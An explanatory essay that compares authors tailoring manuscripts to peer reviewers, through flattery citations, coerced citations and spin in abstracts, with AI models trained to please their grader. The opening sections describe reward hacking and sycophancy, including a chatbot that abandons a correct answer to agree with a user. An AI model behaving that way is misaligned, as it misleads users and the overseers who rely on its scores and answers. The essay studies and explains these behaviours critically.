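# Writing research to please the reviewer, and AI models trained to please their grader

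## What it means to write for the evaluator

Academic journals and conferences use peer review to decide which research to publish. An editor sends a submitted manuscript to other researchers in the same field, and their opinions largely determine whether it is published. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) describes the purposes of peer review as supporting scientific integrity, correcting errors and making decisions about publication and funding more democratic. Authors know as they write that their work will be reviewed. They often have a rough idea of who will review it and what that person likes, and some shape the work to suit.

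Developers of AI models create a similar incentive when they train a model on scores. The model produces answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common, whether or not they are correct. In both settings, the evaluator is whoever or whatever decides the reward, such as a referee, an editor, a person rating a chatbot's answers, or an AI model doing the same job. Tailoring means changing a piece of work to get a better verdict from the evaluator without making the work more correct or useful. To spot tailoring, one has to know roughly how the evaluator reaches a verdict.

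### How a journal reaches its verdict

A manuscript goes first to an editor, who may reject it without consulting anyone. Barnett reports in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* that 40–50% of manuscripts fail at this stage at the publisher F1000, according to its staff. An editor who sees promise in a manuscript picks referees (also called reviewers), typically two or three researchers who know the subject and usually stay anonymous to the authors. Each referee writes a report with a recommendation. The editor reads the reports and rejects the manuscript, accepts it or asks for a revision. In a revision, the authors change the text and answer the comments one by one, the referees look again, and the cycle may repeat.

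Most journals keep referee reports and earlier versions of articles private, but Barnett collected 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish all of them. Reviewers approved the article in 54% of the reviews, had reservations in 38% and withheld approval in 8%. Nearly 30% of the reviews were of a second or later version, so they came after authors had already seen what the referees wanted.

That stage used to be lighter. Bedeian, in *Peer Review and the Social Construction of Knowledge in the Management Discipline* (2004), quotes a colleague's 1998 account of how reports in their field had grown from a page or less to eight single-spaced pages or more, with replies that could run longer than the manuscript. The editor still makes the final decision, but can't be an expert in every specialty the journal covers, and the referees' recommendations often determine the outcome.

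### What authors know about their referees

Before submission, authors have to guess who will review their paper, though they sometimes have help. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* surveyed 322 editors in ecology, economics, medicine, physics and psychology, and found that 61% of the journals let authors recommend both for and against particular reviewers. Conferences commonly publish the names of their programme committee, which may do much of the reviewing, so authors can look up many of their possible reviewers. *The role of author identities in peer review* describes a 2023 theoretical computer science conference where 40 committee members wrote 405 of the 766 reviews.

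Editors' tastes also show in what their journals publish. Bedeian cites research on three management journals from 1982 to 1996, which found that the content of published articles was related to the editors' own fields of interest.

Guessing the individual referee is harder. The article already cited the reviewer in only 13% of Barnett's reviews, so an author who expected to find the referees in the reference list would mostly have been wrong. Knowing what one referee thinks doesn't help much either, since Bedeian gives a range of 0.19 to 0.54 for agreement between referees of the same manuscript, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But authors can know what type of referee to expect. They know which methods their field respects, which results it expects and, where a journal publishes its criteria for referees, what those criteria are. *Managing Your Research Writing For Success*, an article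 of advice for aspiring authors, recommends tailoring research and writing to what referees typically look for. Much of this tailoring is harmless, because referees are right to look for things like a clear question and an adequate sample.

After the first round of review, the author has each referee's requests in writing and no longer has to guess. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* points out that phrasing or a particular angle can give a reviewer away, so the author may even work out who made the requests. The pressure to please a particular person is strongest at this stage.

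### How a grader's score trains a model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. The next stage is more like refereeing. The model receives a prompt, such as a question about whether two medicines are safe together, and produces several answers. A grader, the person or model that scores an AI system's output, gives each answer a number. The training program then adjusts the model's internal parameters slightly, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. After many rounds, the model routinely produces the kind of answer the grader scored well. If the grader gives higher scores to confident answers with tidy headings, the model learns to write that way.

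The grader's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. A restaurant's star rating is likewise a proxy for the quality of its food, and a decent one as long as nobody is trying to raise the rating directly.

Often the grader scores only the finished answer, not how the model produced it. A training signal based on such a score is called an outcome reward. A maths teacher who marks only the last line of each solution gives outcome rewards, and a pupil whose two mistakes cancel out gets full marks.

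Reward hacking means raising a proxy score without serving the purpose the proxy stands for. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, some will soon hang up on difficult callers, which raises the number of closed calls without helping customers.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what its user or rater favours rather than what is true. For example, a chatbot correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user says he is fairly sure it is Sydney, and the chatbot apologises and agrees with him. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers on the subject. One explanation it reports is that a model trained on human approval learns to produce what wins approval, and accuracy matters only as far as the raters reward it.

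Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours count. Most included flattery and unwarranted praise, but they were divided over softened feedback and the avoidance of criticism, where the model says nothing false. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and assume nothing about intent. That rule is sensible for manuscripts too, because a judge can compare the text with the evidence but will rarely learn what the author was thinking.

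### A test for tailoring

Authors should consider their readers. One of the older arguments for peer review, which Bedeian repeats, is that it improves work before any referee reads it, because authors try to anticipate criticisms and address them. So we can't judge a change just by knowing that the author made it with the evaluator in mind. It is more useful to ask whether a well-informed judge with different tastes and nothing to gain would still see the change as an improvement.

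Suppose a referee complains that a trial of a sleeping pill had no placebo group, and the authors run it again with one. Any competent judge would prefer the new version, whatever school they belong to. They would also prefer a clearer version of a muddled paragraph. A new citation to an earlier trial of the same pill helps readers, so a judge with no stake in it would want it included even if the referee ran that trial and gains from the citation. But if the same referee asks the authors to cite five of his papers on an unrelated drug, the only reason to add them is his own interest.

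Taste is separate from interest. Some referees prefer Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior estimate of how likely a hypothesis is, and others prefer frequentist methods, which don't use a prior. The two often give the same qualitative answer, as the biologist Yoder notes in Denim and Tweed's *No, peer reviewers have not forced 22 percent of chemists* (2025). The blog post gives several other examples of such preferences from an author's experience, including the design of a figure, the choice of a specialised term, and the choice between a detailed simulation and a simpler mathematical model. An author who switches methods only because the referee likes the other one is, strictly speaking, tailoring. A judge with the opposite preference would see neither improvement nor harm, and a judge of research shouldn't spend much time on such changes.

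Changes to the strength of a claim are harder to judge. Suppose a referee says that "causes" is too strong, and the authors change it to "may contribute to". If the study was observational, with no random assignment, a disinterested judge will welcome the weaker wording. If it was a large, clean experiment whose result contradicts the referee's own theory, the same edit makes the paper worse. Applying the test therefore requires looking at the evidence as well as the wording.

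It also has a weakness, because the judge it calls for may be hard to find. Bedeian cites work suggesting that editorial board members respond well to the methods, theory and even the style of people who trained as they did. In a small field, all the well-informed people may have much the same tastes, and then it takes someone from a neighbouring field to notice.

### Frey's argument and Bedeian's survey

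In *Publishing as Prostitution?*, the economist Bruno Frey (2003) argues that authors slavishly follow referees' demands because academic careers depend on publication in refereed journals. The referees are anonymous and have no property rights in the journal they advise. In a passage reproduced in Past Speaks' *Academics as Prostitutes*, Frey defines intellectual prostitution as "acting against one's convictions in order to get a reward". He adds that people who refuse mostly go unseen, because they never enter academic life or have to leave it.

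His remedy is to split the two jobs that referees now do. The editor, who does have a stake in the journal, should decide whether a paper is worth publishing, and referees should only offer suggestions, which the author may disregard. This would remove most of the incentive to give in to referees, but it would also let authors ignore a referee who has found a real mistake. Bedeian's version, in which editors hold firm on factual errors and give authors leeway on debatable points, seems better here.

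Frey argues from incentives. A survey that Bedeian published in the same year, 2003, gives a sense of how often authors do give in. It covered 173 lead authors whose articles had appeared in the *Academy of Management Journal* and the *Academy of Management Review* between 1999 and 2001. Nearly 25% said they had made changes they felt were incorrect to placate a referee or editor, and 38.7% believed that some of the revisions asked of them came from an editor's or referee's personal preferences. When asked about their own refereeing, 36.6% admitted to having reviewed a manuscript they felt incompetent to judge.

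These figures cover only authors whose papers were accepted. The sample leaves out anyone who refused the changes and then withdrew the paper or had it rejected, much as Frey's account of who leaves academia would predict. Authors who gave in without minding, or who have since forgotten about it, would not have said yes.

A more serious objection is that an author's belief that a change was wrong doesn't make it wrong. Yoder raises it against a later survey, in which Frédérique Bordignon, a French research integrity officer, asked chemists whether they had made changes "that you thought were incorrect (i.e. introducing an error)" under pressure from reviewers. Of those who answered, 22% said yes, and headlines announced that one chemist in five had deliberately put errors into papers. Yoder replies that the question also covers ordinary disagreements with no clear factual answer, in which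 the editor sided with the referee. Sometimes, too, the author is sure but mistaken. (The chemists who answered may also not be typical. Chemistry World, writing about what appears to be the same survey, reports that Bordignon contacted 50,000 authors and heard back from almost a thousand.) The point about wording applies equally to Bedeian's question. His 25% measures how many authors went against their own judgement, and we don't know how many errors got into print as a result.

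Still, Frey was describing authors who go against their own judgement, and some evidence suggests that pressure contributes to this. Shibayama and Baba (2015), in *Dishonest conformity in peer review*, surveyed Japanese life scientists and found that a majority follow referees' instructions rather than refute them. Scientists facing strong competition conformed more often, as did associate professors compared with full professors. If authors gave way only because referees had convinced them, it is not obvious why competition would matter. The difference by rank is more ambiguous, since full professors may be better at arguing back.

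Referees may still do more good than harm. *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions* cites a survey of authors with accepted papers at 56 computer science conferences. Of these authors, 34.1% called the reviews very helpful in improving the paper, 52.7% somewhat helpful and 13.2% not at all helpful, though having a paper accepted may have made them remember the reviews more kindly. Bedeian accepts that qualified referees add value and that authors want their suggestions. Siemroth (2024), in *Economics peer review*, thinks that most referees and editors do a great job but that the process often turns out badly anyway. The conference survey is compatible with the earlier figures, because an author can follow six good suggestions from a report and a seventh that he thinks is wrong.

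The reader of the published article can't tell the seventh change from the other six. Frey (2009) complains in *Economists in the PITS?* that papers appear "as if they were in their virginal state", with no sign of what the authors changed, willingly or unwillingly. A judge therefore has to work from the manuscript itself, and it makes sense to do the quickest checks first. It takes only a few minutes to go through the reference list and see whom the paper cites and whether its argument relies on those citations. Next, the judge should compare each claim in the abstract with the results. The analysis comes last because it takes the longest to check and may require the original plan, the data and a record of everything the authors tried.

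## Checking the reference list: cited referees and coerced citations

A research paper cites earlier work to support its statements and to show readers where a method or idea came from. Citations also benefit the researchers and journals cited, because universities count them when deciding on promotions and journals gain standing from them. So an author who wants a referee's goodwill can seek it by adding a line to the reference list. Some authors do this before submission, guessing who the referees will be. Others add citations later because a referee or editor has asked for them.

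### Citing likely referees before submission

In *What do you cite?*, an ordinary piece of publishing advice, Harzing (2023) tells authors to look up the editor and likely reviewers and cite their key publications. She asks them to imagine having written seminal work on a topic and then receiving a manuscript that ignores it. She says every such reference must also support the argument, and that she isn't recommending flattery or bribes. She has lost count of how often papers have cited her for something her work had nothing to do with.

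An author who follows all of this advice will read some relevant work he had missed, which any judge would welcome. If he follows only the first half, he will pad the list with what Frandsen and Nicolaisen (2011) call flattery citations.

Papers that cite their referees tend to differ from other papers in several ways, which makes it hard to find out whether flattery works. In *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) tried to account for these differences at two conferences, the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC). At both, authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities, so authors could only guess whom to cite. The researchers analysed the scores that reviewers gave independently, before any discussion.

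The most obvious confounder is the quality of the paper. A submission outside the conference's subject will probably cite few of its reviewers and get low scores. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore used only papers that had at least one cited and one uncited reviewer, and compared the scores those reviewers gave to the same paper. They also adjusted for the reviewer's expertise, seniority and interest in reviewing the paper. Cited reviewers may be more senior, for example, and senior reviewers may be more lenient.

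An uncited reviewer could still have given a low score because the paper overlooked his relevant work. At EC, reviewers reported missing literature in 110 of the 849 paper-reviewer pairs. The researchers read these cases and found only three in which the reviewer's complaint about his own missing work justified a lower score. They removed those three papers.

After all this, reviewers still gave higher scores to papers that cited them. At EC the difference was 0.23 points on a 5-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.40. At ICML, which used a 6-point scale, it was 0.16 points across 1,031 papers. A stricter comparison of closely matched reviewers gave a difference of 0.42 points, but it included only 60 papers and its interval ran from 0.10 to 0.73.

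To show how much such a difference matters, Stelmakh and colleagues ranked the submissions by average score. One extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up by 11% on average. If the effect is linear, 0.23 points would move it up by about 2.5% (0.23 × 11%), or roughly 12 places among EC's 496 submissions. Reviewers score in whole points, so perhaps one cited reviewer in four gives an extra point and the rest give none. These conferences accept about a fifth of submissions, and a dozen places matters only to a paper near the cut-off.

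The author also has to guess correctly who the reviewers will be. Only 30% of ICML submissions cited work by any of their reviewers, so most citations added on speculation would go to people who never see the manuscript. The 2.5% is the value of a correct guess, and the average guess must be worth much less.

The effect itself is in some doubt, because cited reviewers may be more lenient for a reason that the conferences did not record. Reviewers may also rightly think better of a paper that makes good use of their work. Stelmakh and colleagues did not adjust for this, reasoning that the other reviewers can see the same citation and credit it too.

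The earlier studies they summarise had less clear results. Sugimoto and Cronin (2013) examined the editorial records of an information science journal. Cited reviewers recommended acceptance over rejection more often than uncited ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included recommendations to revise. The study did not control for paper quality or reviewer identity. Schriger and colleagues (2016) found that cited reviewers at an emergency medicine journal gave higher scores, but concluded that those reviewers may simply have received better manuscripts.

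Beverly and Allman (2013) checked for this using submissions to a 2010 conference on internet measurement. Among long papers, acceptance had a correlation of 0.21 with the number of references to that year's committee. The correlation was 0.13 for references to people who had served the year before but had since left and had no say in the decision. This suggests that part of the association did not come from pleasing the committee, though with 109 long papers the difference between the two correlations could be chance.

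Barnett's study of open reviews, *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, found no benefit from citing a reviewer in the first version of an article. Cited reviewers were, if anything, slightly less likely to approve it than other reviewers of the same article, though the difference was within the range of chance. The journals ask reviewers to judge whether an article is valid and to ignore its novelty and interest, which may leave less room for goodwill than at a conference where papers compete for places. On this evidence, citing a likely referee may bring a small advantage at a selective venue, but an author shouldn't expect more.

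### Editors who ask for citations to their journal

Barnett quotes an article published in 2024 whose authors write that they are citing 13 references at the reviewers' strong request "although they are completely irrelevant to the present work". Few authors are so open about coercive citation, in which an editor or referee demands citations that serve their own interests and not the manuscript.

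Early in Eric Fong's career, two reputable journals asked him to add citations to their own articles without giving a reason. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *UAH professors expose the “uncomfortably common” practice of coercive citation*, he complied because he needed the publications for tenure, and decided to study the practice once he had tenure. He and his colleague Allen Wilhite emailed a survey to 50,000 academics. The editors' motive was easy to identify, because a journal's impact factor, a widely used measure of its standing, depends on how often articles cite it, including articles in the journal itself.

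Wilhite and Fong published the results in *Science* in 2012. *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012) quotes their narrow definition of coercion. A request counted as coercive if the editor gave no sign that the manuscript lacked attribution, suggested no specific articles, authors or body of work, and only directed the authors to the editor's own journal. A request such as "you have overlooked our 2009 trial of this drug" doesn't meet the definition, even if the journal gains from the citation.

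The survey drew 6,672 responses from US academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business. According to The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations*, 40% knew of coercive citation and half of those, or about one in five respondents, had experienced it. Masip (2012), in *Coercive citations in academic journals*, adds that 86% considered coercion inappropriate, while 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known to coerce. Since these percentages add up to 143, at least 43% of respondents must have held both views.

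The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Journal Editors Coerce Authors to Self Cite* (2012) describes the 57% as people who would agree to an editor's request. Masip's version is closer to how Fong and Wilhite later described the result. It is also more worrying, because if authors add the citations in advance, the editor never has to ask and there is no letter to complain about.

In the comments below the Scholarly Kitchen post, one author reproduced a rejection letter from 2012. The editor thought the paper was better suited to another journal and gave its lack of references to his own journal as confirmation. That may have been a fair judgement, and Harzing likewise advises authors who can't find a relevant article in a journal to consider submitting elsewhere. But an author who gets such a letter might well add references to a few articles from the next journal they try.

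The survey asked people to remember events from the previous five years, and some may have confused one journal with another or misread a legitimate request. The post's author accepts that such errors could explain the many journals that only one respondent named. But they are a poor explanation for journals that many people named independently, such as the one that received 49 mentions. About 13% of the people contacted replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so.

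Fong and Wilhite (2017), in *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, extended the survey to 18 disciplines. They received about 12,000 responses (a 10.5% response rate), and 14.1% of respondents reported coercion by an editor. More than 40% said they would probably add citations before submitting to a journal known for asking for them. 15% said they tended to favour citations to high-impact journals in grant proposals, even when these were of marginal importance to the proposal. The dataset includes some of the responses used in the 2012 study, so it does not independently confirm that study's result.

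It does show more clearly whom editors ask. Assistant professors had about 40% higher odds of having experienced coercion than full professors, and papers with many authors attracted fewer requests. Fong had predicted this, reasoning that editors who know they are acting improperly will choose people with little power and tell as few of them as possible. Marketing, information systems, finance and management had the highest rates, and mathematics and physics the lowest. Higher-ranked journals coerced more than lower-ranked ones, the opposite of what Fong and Wilhite had expected. They can't tell whether success tempts editors to coerce or whether years of coerced citations helped those journals rise in the rankings.

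Respondents who had experienced coercion were also more willing to pad their next manuscript with citations. But they only said what they would do, so we don't know how many of them did it.

### How many referees do it

Referees, unlike editors, usually want citations to their own papers. In a 2008 survey of 220 researchers at a US environmental health institute, 22.7% said a reviewer had required unnecessary references to the reviewer's publications. In another survey that Barnett cites, the figure was 7%. As Stelmakh and colleagues point out, authors rarely know who their reviewers are, so some may have mistaken a recommendation of someone else's work for self-promotion.

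A publisher does know who the reviewers are. Fennell and Baas (2019), in *Citation manipulation*, used the records of their employer, Elsevier, a large journal publisher. From 506,614 reviewers, they selected the 54,821 who had reviewed at least five papers, published at least five, and received at least one citation from a paper they had reviewed. They calculated what share of each reviewer's citations came from papers that person had reviewed. The median was about 1%. They then took more than 1,000 reviewers with unusual patterns and checked whether the citations had entered the papers during peer review.

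They classed 98.5% of the reviewers as innocent, 1.4% as moderately suspicious and 0.1% as highly suspicious. In the last group, more than 90% of the citations had been added during review. Fennell and Baas admit that the cut-offs are arbitrary. Wageningen University & Research's *Elsevier works with Wageningen University to detect and prevent citation manipulation* reports that 0.8% of reviewers were suspicious with a cut-off of 50%, but warns that some citations were added for good reasons. Kleis's *WUR and Elsevier expose citation fraud* puts the number of suspects at 433.

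The figures of 0.8% of reviewers and 22.7% of authors could both be right, because each author meets many reviewers. Suppose that 0.8% of referees always demand citations and an author publishes ten papers with three referees each. The chance of meeting at least one such referee is 1 − 0.992³⁰, or about 21%. Real referees aren't distributed so evenly, but a very small number of offenders could still account for what the surveys found.

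The Elsevier method will also miss people. It looks for reviewers who get an unusual share of their citations from papers they have reviewed, so a famous scientist who asks for one citation in every report will hardly stand out. It works best on extreme cases, such as a reviewer whom Fennell and Baas call Dr X. Dr X had reviewed 152 published papers, and 146 of them cited Dr X's work, with almost ten references each.

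### What happens when the author adds the citation

The surveys and the Elsevier records can't show whether adding a citation changes the referee's verdict. Barnett could examine this directly in his collection of open reviews. Reviewers at these journals sign their reports, so authors don't know who their reviewers are when they write the first version but do when they revise it. The journals have no academic editor to overrule a reviewer. An article passes review with two approvals, or with one approval and two verdicts of "approved with reservations".

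Barnett compared reviewers of the same version of the same article, so differences between them can't be due to one having read a better paper. The sample was large enough to analyse first and later versions separately. The table gives the estimated chance of full approval with and without each kind of citation, with the odds ratio and its 99.4% confidence interval in brackets. The interval is wider than the usual 95% interval because he ran several tests.

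| | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Article cites the reviewer | 46% with, 51% without (0.84; 0.69–1.03) | 60% with, 48% without (1.61; 1.16–2.23) |
| Report cites the reviewer's own articles | 37% with, 51% without (0.57; 0.44–0.73) | 14% with, 51% without (0.15; 0.08–0.30) |
| Report cites other people's articles | 37% with, 53% without (0.53; 0.44–0.64) | 17% with, 52% without (0.18; 0.10–0.30) |

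An odds ratio compares the odds of approval in two groups. A 60% chance means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and a 48% chance means odds of about 0.92, so the odds ratio is roughly 1.6. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The interval for first versions includes 1, so it is compatible with citations having no effect. For later versions, one citation to the reviewer seemed to be enough to raise the odds of approval, and further citations brought no steady increase.

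About 6% of reports cited the reviewer's own articles, and those reviewers were much less likely to approve. In an unplanned analysis, Barnett looked at 441 reviews where the article's first version did not cite the reviewer and the reviewer's first report cited their own work. Reviewers approved 92% of second versions that cited them and 76% of those that didn't. The odds ratio was 3.5 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 6.1), but this comparison did not match reviewers of the same article.

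Barnett concludes that some reviewers treat approval as part of a transaction. But 76% of the reviewers who didn't get the citation approved the article anyway, so an author who declines a pointless request is taking a smaller risk than he may think.

### Requests that point to a real gap

These reviewers may have noticed a real gap, since an expert's own papers are often relevant. Only 5% of the editors in the survey of journal policies described earlier objected to reviewers citing their own articles. Stelmakh and colleagues checked 63 pairings of a paper with an uncited reviewer at ICML and found three in which the missing citation would have justified a lower score.

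The bottom row of the table supports this explanation. Reviewers who cited other people's work withheld approval about as often as those who cited their own, although they had nothing obvious to gain. But those who cited other people's work were also more likely to reject the article, while those who cited their own mostly stopped at reservations. Barnett suggests that the latter may have wanted to give the authors a chance to add the citation. Equally, reviewers may know their own papers so well that they notice small omissions, which don't justify rejection.

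The wording of the requests is just as mixed. Barnett took a random sample of 20 reports that cited the reviewer's own work. One reviewer explained that "true bugs" means a particular group of insects that doesn't include aphids, and referred to a figure showing the classification. A reader could check this and would benefit from the correction. Another reviewer listed a few more publications the authors "might consider referencing" and gave no reason. A third report, which seemed at least partly AI-written, contained six citations to the reviewer's work without justification.

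Other studies that Barnett cites give more reason for suspicion. One found that reviewers were more likely to give no reason for a suggested citation when it was to their own work. Another found that authors were more likely to add the reviewer's own articles than other articles the reviewer had suggested. Unless the reviewers' own articles were more useful, authors were trying to please the reviewers.

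eLife published Barnett's study with its peer reviews. One reviewer objected that authors who refuse to add a citation may refuse other requests too, and if they also decline to redo a faulty analysis, the reviewer has a good reason to withhold approval. Barnett replied that this is not a confounder, because stubborn authors would receive just as many citation requests as compliant ones, but never fully answered the objection.

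His reply works for comparing reviewers who ask for citations with reviewers who don't. But the analysis of 441 reviews compares authors who added the citation with authors who didn't, and stubborn authors will mostly be in the second group. Some of the gap between 92% and 76% may therefore reflect other problems they didn't fix. The same could be true of the result for later versions generally, since a new citation to a reviewer is often a sign that the authors took his report seriously. Barnett did not read the authors' replies to the reviewers, which would be necessary to settle this.

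Another reviewer of Barnett's paper warned against attributing motives to reviewers, partly because much of the pattern weakens or disappears if "approved with reservations" counts as approval. Barnett toned down the language and changed the title. A different reviewer suggested that a well-justified request might mean the person making it knows the literature better than the other reviewers. Barnett found the idea interesting but hard to test, because such reviewers may only know their own work better.

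Another complaint was that the abstract highlighted the positive result for later versions and left out the result for first versions. The published abstract includes both. The study is still the best direct evidence that citations and verdicts are linked during revision, but it can't show how many of those citations the articles needed.

### Telling a needed citation from a tailored one

A judge can often assess a single citation better than these studies can, because he can read the sentence it supports. He can start by checking when the citation was added. If the journal publishes earlier versions, or the authors posted a draft online, he can compare the reference lists and mark what is new. Any published referee reports will show who asked for the citation and why. A late addition proves little, since good referees do find missing work, but it helps the judge choose which citations to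 examine.

Next, he should read the sentence with the citation covered. If a paper on a sleeping pill says that the drug doubles the risk of falls in people over 80, the reader needs a source for that figure. If the sentence says only that insomnia is a common problem and eight references follow, the reader would lose nothing if six of them were removed. Harzing specifically warns authors against slipping papers by likely reviewers into a block of references like this.

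If the sentence does need support, the judge should open the cited paper and check that it contains the claim. The abstract will often be enough. He should also ask whether it is the right source. A referee's small study from last year may mention the risk of falls in passing, while an older and larger trial measured it. Citing both would be fine, but citing only the referee's study makes the paper slightly worse, even though the citation is relevant.

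It is worth asking who benefits only after that. Elsevier's advice to editors, *Top tips on identifying citation misconduct*, treats it as a warning sign when a reviewer suggests an excessive number of citations that all relate to one group of authors or one set of journals. In a finished paper, the judge can sort the references by author and journal to see whether the weak ones share either. If six of the eight insomnia references share a co-author and none of them appeared in the first draft, a referee's request is a likely explanation.

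Coercion isn't the only reason a paper may cite one researcher many times. As *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* notes, authors also add references to honour a former adviser or a head of department. In a small specialty, one laboratory may have done most of the relevant work. A judge should therefore consider the researcher's name last. A judge who starts with the name will suspect every citation to a prominent researcher, including those the paper needs.

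When the referee's request is available, the judge can check whether it identifies a problem that someone else could verify. "Your method fails on small samples, as we showed in 2018" does, and the authors should deal with the problem as well as add the reference. If they only add the reference, they have satisfied the referee without fixing the paper. "Please refer to some further references" doesn't identify a problem, so the authors can reasonably ask what the references are for.

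How much a tailored citation should count against a paper depends on what it is used to support. Six needless references to insomnia research waste a little of the reader's time and inflate somebody's citation count, but they don't change the trial's results, so the judge can ignore them. It is more serious if the authors justify their dose, their choice of outcome or their main conclusion with a source that doesn't support it, because then part of the argument is unsupported, whoever asked for the citation.

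## Checking the abstract against the results: spin

A misleading abstract can change what readers believe about a paper's findings, which a padded reference list seldom does. Many readers see only the abstract, the short summary at the top of a paper. In *A Brief Overview of Spin*, van Hoesel cites a study in which 98.6% of health academics and researchers read the abstract first. Clinicians often read no further because they lack time or the full article is behind a paywall. An author who hopes to win over an editor therefore has good reason to describe the results as flatteringly as possible in the abstract.

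Spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are. Researchers have studied it mainly in randomised trials of medical treatments, where it is easiest to recognise. Before a trial starts, its authors choose a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked. The difference between the groups on that outcome may turn out not to be statistically significant, which usually means that a treatment with no effect would produce a difference at least that large more than 5% of the time. The trial has then failed to show a benefit, and an abstract that leaves readers thinking otherwise contains spin.

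### The main forms

In an invented trial, 100 people with insomnia get a sleeping pill and another 100 get a placebo. The primary outcome is the change in sleep per night after eight weeks. People on the pill gain 40 minutes and people on the placebo gain 31. The 9-minute difference is not significant (95% confidence interval −6 to 24, p = 0.24). The pill does better on one of six secondary outcomes, with people on it falling asleep 8 minutes sooner than those on the placebo (p = 0.025). Morning drowsiness affects 18 people on the pill and 7 on the placebo.

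The authors could still make this look like a success by reporting the change within the pill group, whose members slept 40 minutes longer than before the trial (p < 0.001). But the placebo group improved by nearly as much, so most of the gain can't be attributed to the pill.

The authors could also lead with the secondary outcome. With six outcomes, a useless pill has about a 26% chance of reaching significance on at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶, if the outcomes are independent). Subgroups offer the same opportunity, since if the authors divide the patients by age, sex and severity, the pill will probably look good in at least one group.

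Another form of spin is to treat "no significant difference" as "equivalent". Suppose the trial had compared the new pill with an established drug, with the same results. The researchers might write that the new pill is as effective as the old one. But the interval runs from 6 minutes worse to 24 minutes better, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable difference. To show equivalence, the researchers would first have to state the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and the whole interval would then have to fall within that limit.

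Muller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?*, list several variants of spin. The abstract of a trial with two primary outcomes, for example, may mention only the one that reached significance. Trial authors may also report the primary outcome only at the time point when it looked best.

The most common form of spin depends on the field. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* covers 51 abstracts of trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. In their results sections, 11 stressed a within-group change, 8 a secondary outcome and only one a subgroup. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* covers trials in a blood cancer. The most common form there was optimistic wording, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging" or a "trend toward improvement",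 which appeared in 20 of 71 trials. Unsupported claims of equivalence appeared in 5.

### Checking an abstract line by line

The abstract of the sleeping pill trial might read:

> Patients taking the pill slept 40 minutes longer per night (p < 0.001) and fell asleep significantly faster than those on placebo. The pill is an effective and well-tolerated treatment for insomnia.

Both results in the first sentence are correct, so checking the figures alone won't reveal a problem. The judge first has to identify the primary outcome. The authors may name it in the methods section or in the trial's public registration. If they don't, the judge can often infer it from the sample size calculation, because authors normally work out how many patients they need to detect a change in the primary outcome. The dentistry researchers identified it this way in 28 of their 51 trials.

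The judge can then take each claim and look for the result that is supposed to support it.

| Claim in the abstract | What the results show |
|---|---|
| Slept 40 minutes longer (p < 0.001) | This compares patients with themselves before the trial. Compared with placebo, they gained 9 minutes, which is not significant. |
| Fell asleep significantly faster | True, by 8 minutes, but this is one of six secondary outcomes and the other five showed no significant difference. |
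| Effective | The primary outcome doesn't support this. |
| Well tolerated | Drowsiness was more than twice as common with the pill. |

Next, the judge should go through the results and see what is missing from the abstract. Here the most important omission is the comparison with placebo on the primary outcome. No single sentence in the abstract would reveal this, because the problem is a sentence the authors didn't write. A faithful version would be:

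> The pill did not significantly increase sleep time compared with placebo (difference 9 minutes, 95% confidence interval −6 to 24). Patients taking it fell asleep 8 minutes sooner, which was the only significant difference among six secondary outcomes. More of them reported morning drowsiness (18, against 7 on placebo).

This version doesn't call the pill useless, which would also go too far, since the data are compatible with a gain of 24 minutes.

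Software can do part of this work. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested whether small language models could tell if a reported outcome matched the primary one. In one example, the primary outcome was pain severity and the range of motion of the knee, while the reported outcome was only "pain". A majority vote of three models was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right for about 79%. About a quarter of the pairs that the models accepted as matching were different. A judge could use such a tool to pick out suspicious abstracts but would still have to read them.

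### How common spin is

The standard study is by Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. They examined 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome that was not significant. Two readers assessed each article with a standard form that the team had developed and piloted.

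They found spin in 18% of the titles, and in the abstracts, in 37.5% of the results sections and 58.3% of the conclusions. Spin was less common in the main text, where it appeared in 29.2% of the results sections, 43.1% of the discussions and 50% of the conclusions. In both the abstract and the main text, it was more common in the conclusions than in the results, where the numbers limit what authors can claim. A judge who is short of time should therefore compare the last sentence of the abstract with the result for the primary outcome.

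The estimate for abstract conclusions is rough because it comes from only 72 trials (95% confidence interval 46% to 70%), but later studies have often found similar rates. Ajdovec and colleagues cite manual audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. In *A cross-sectional study assessing visual abstracts of randomized trials revealed inadequate reporting* (2024), the figure was 55% for 101 trials that leading journals published between 2021 and 2023.

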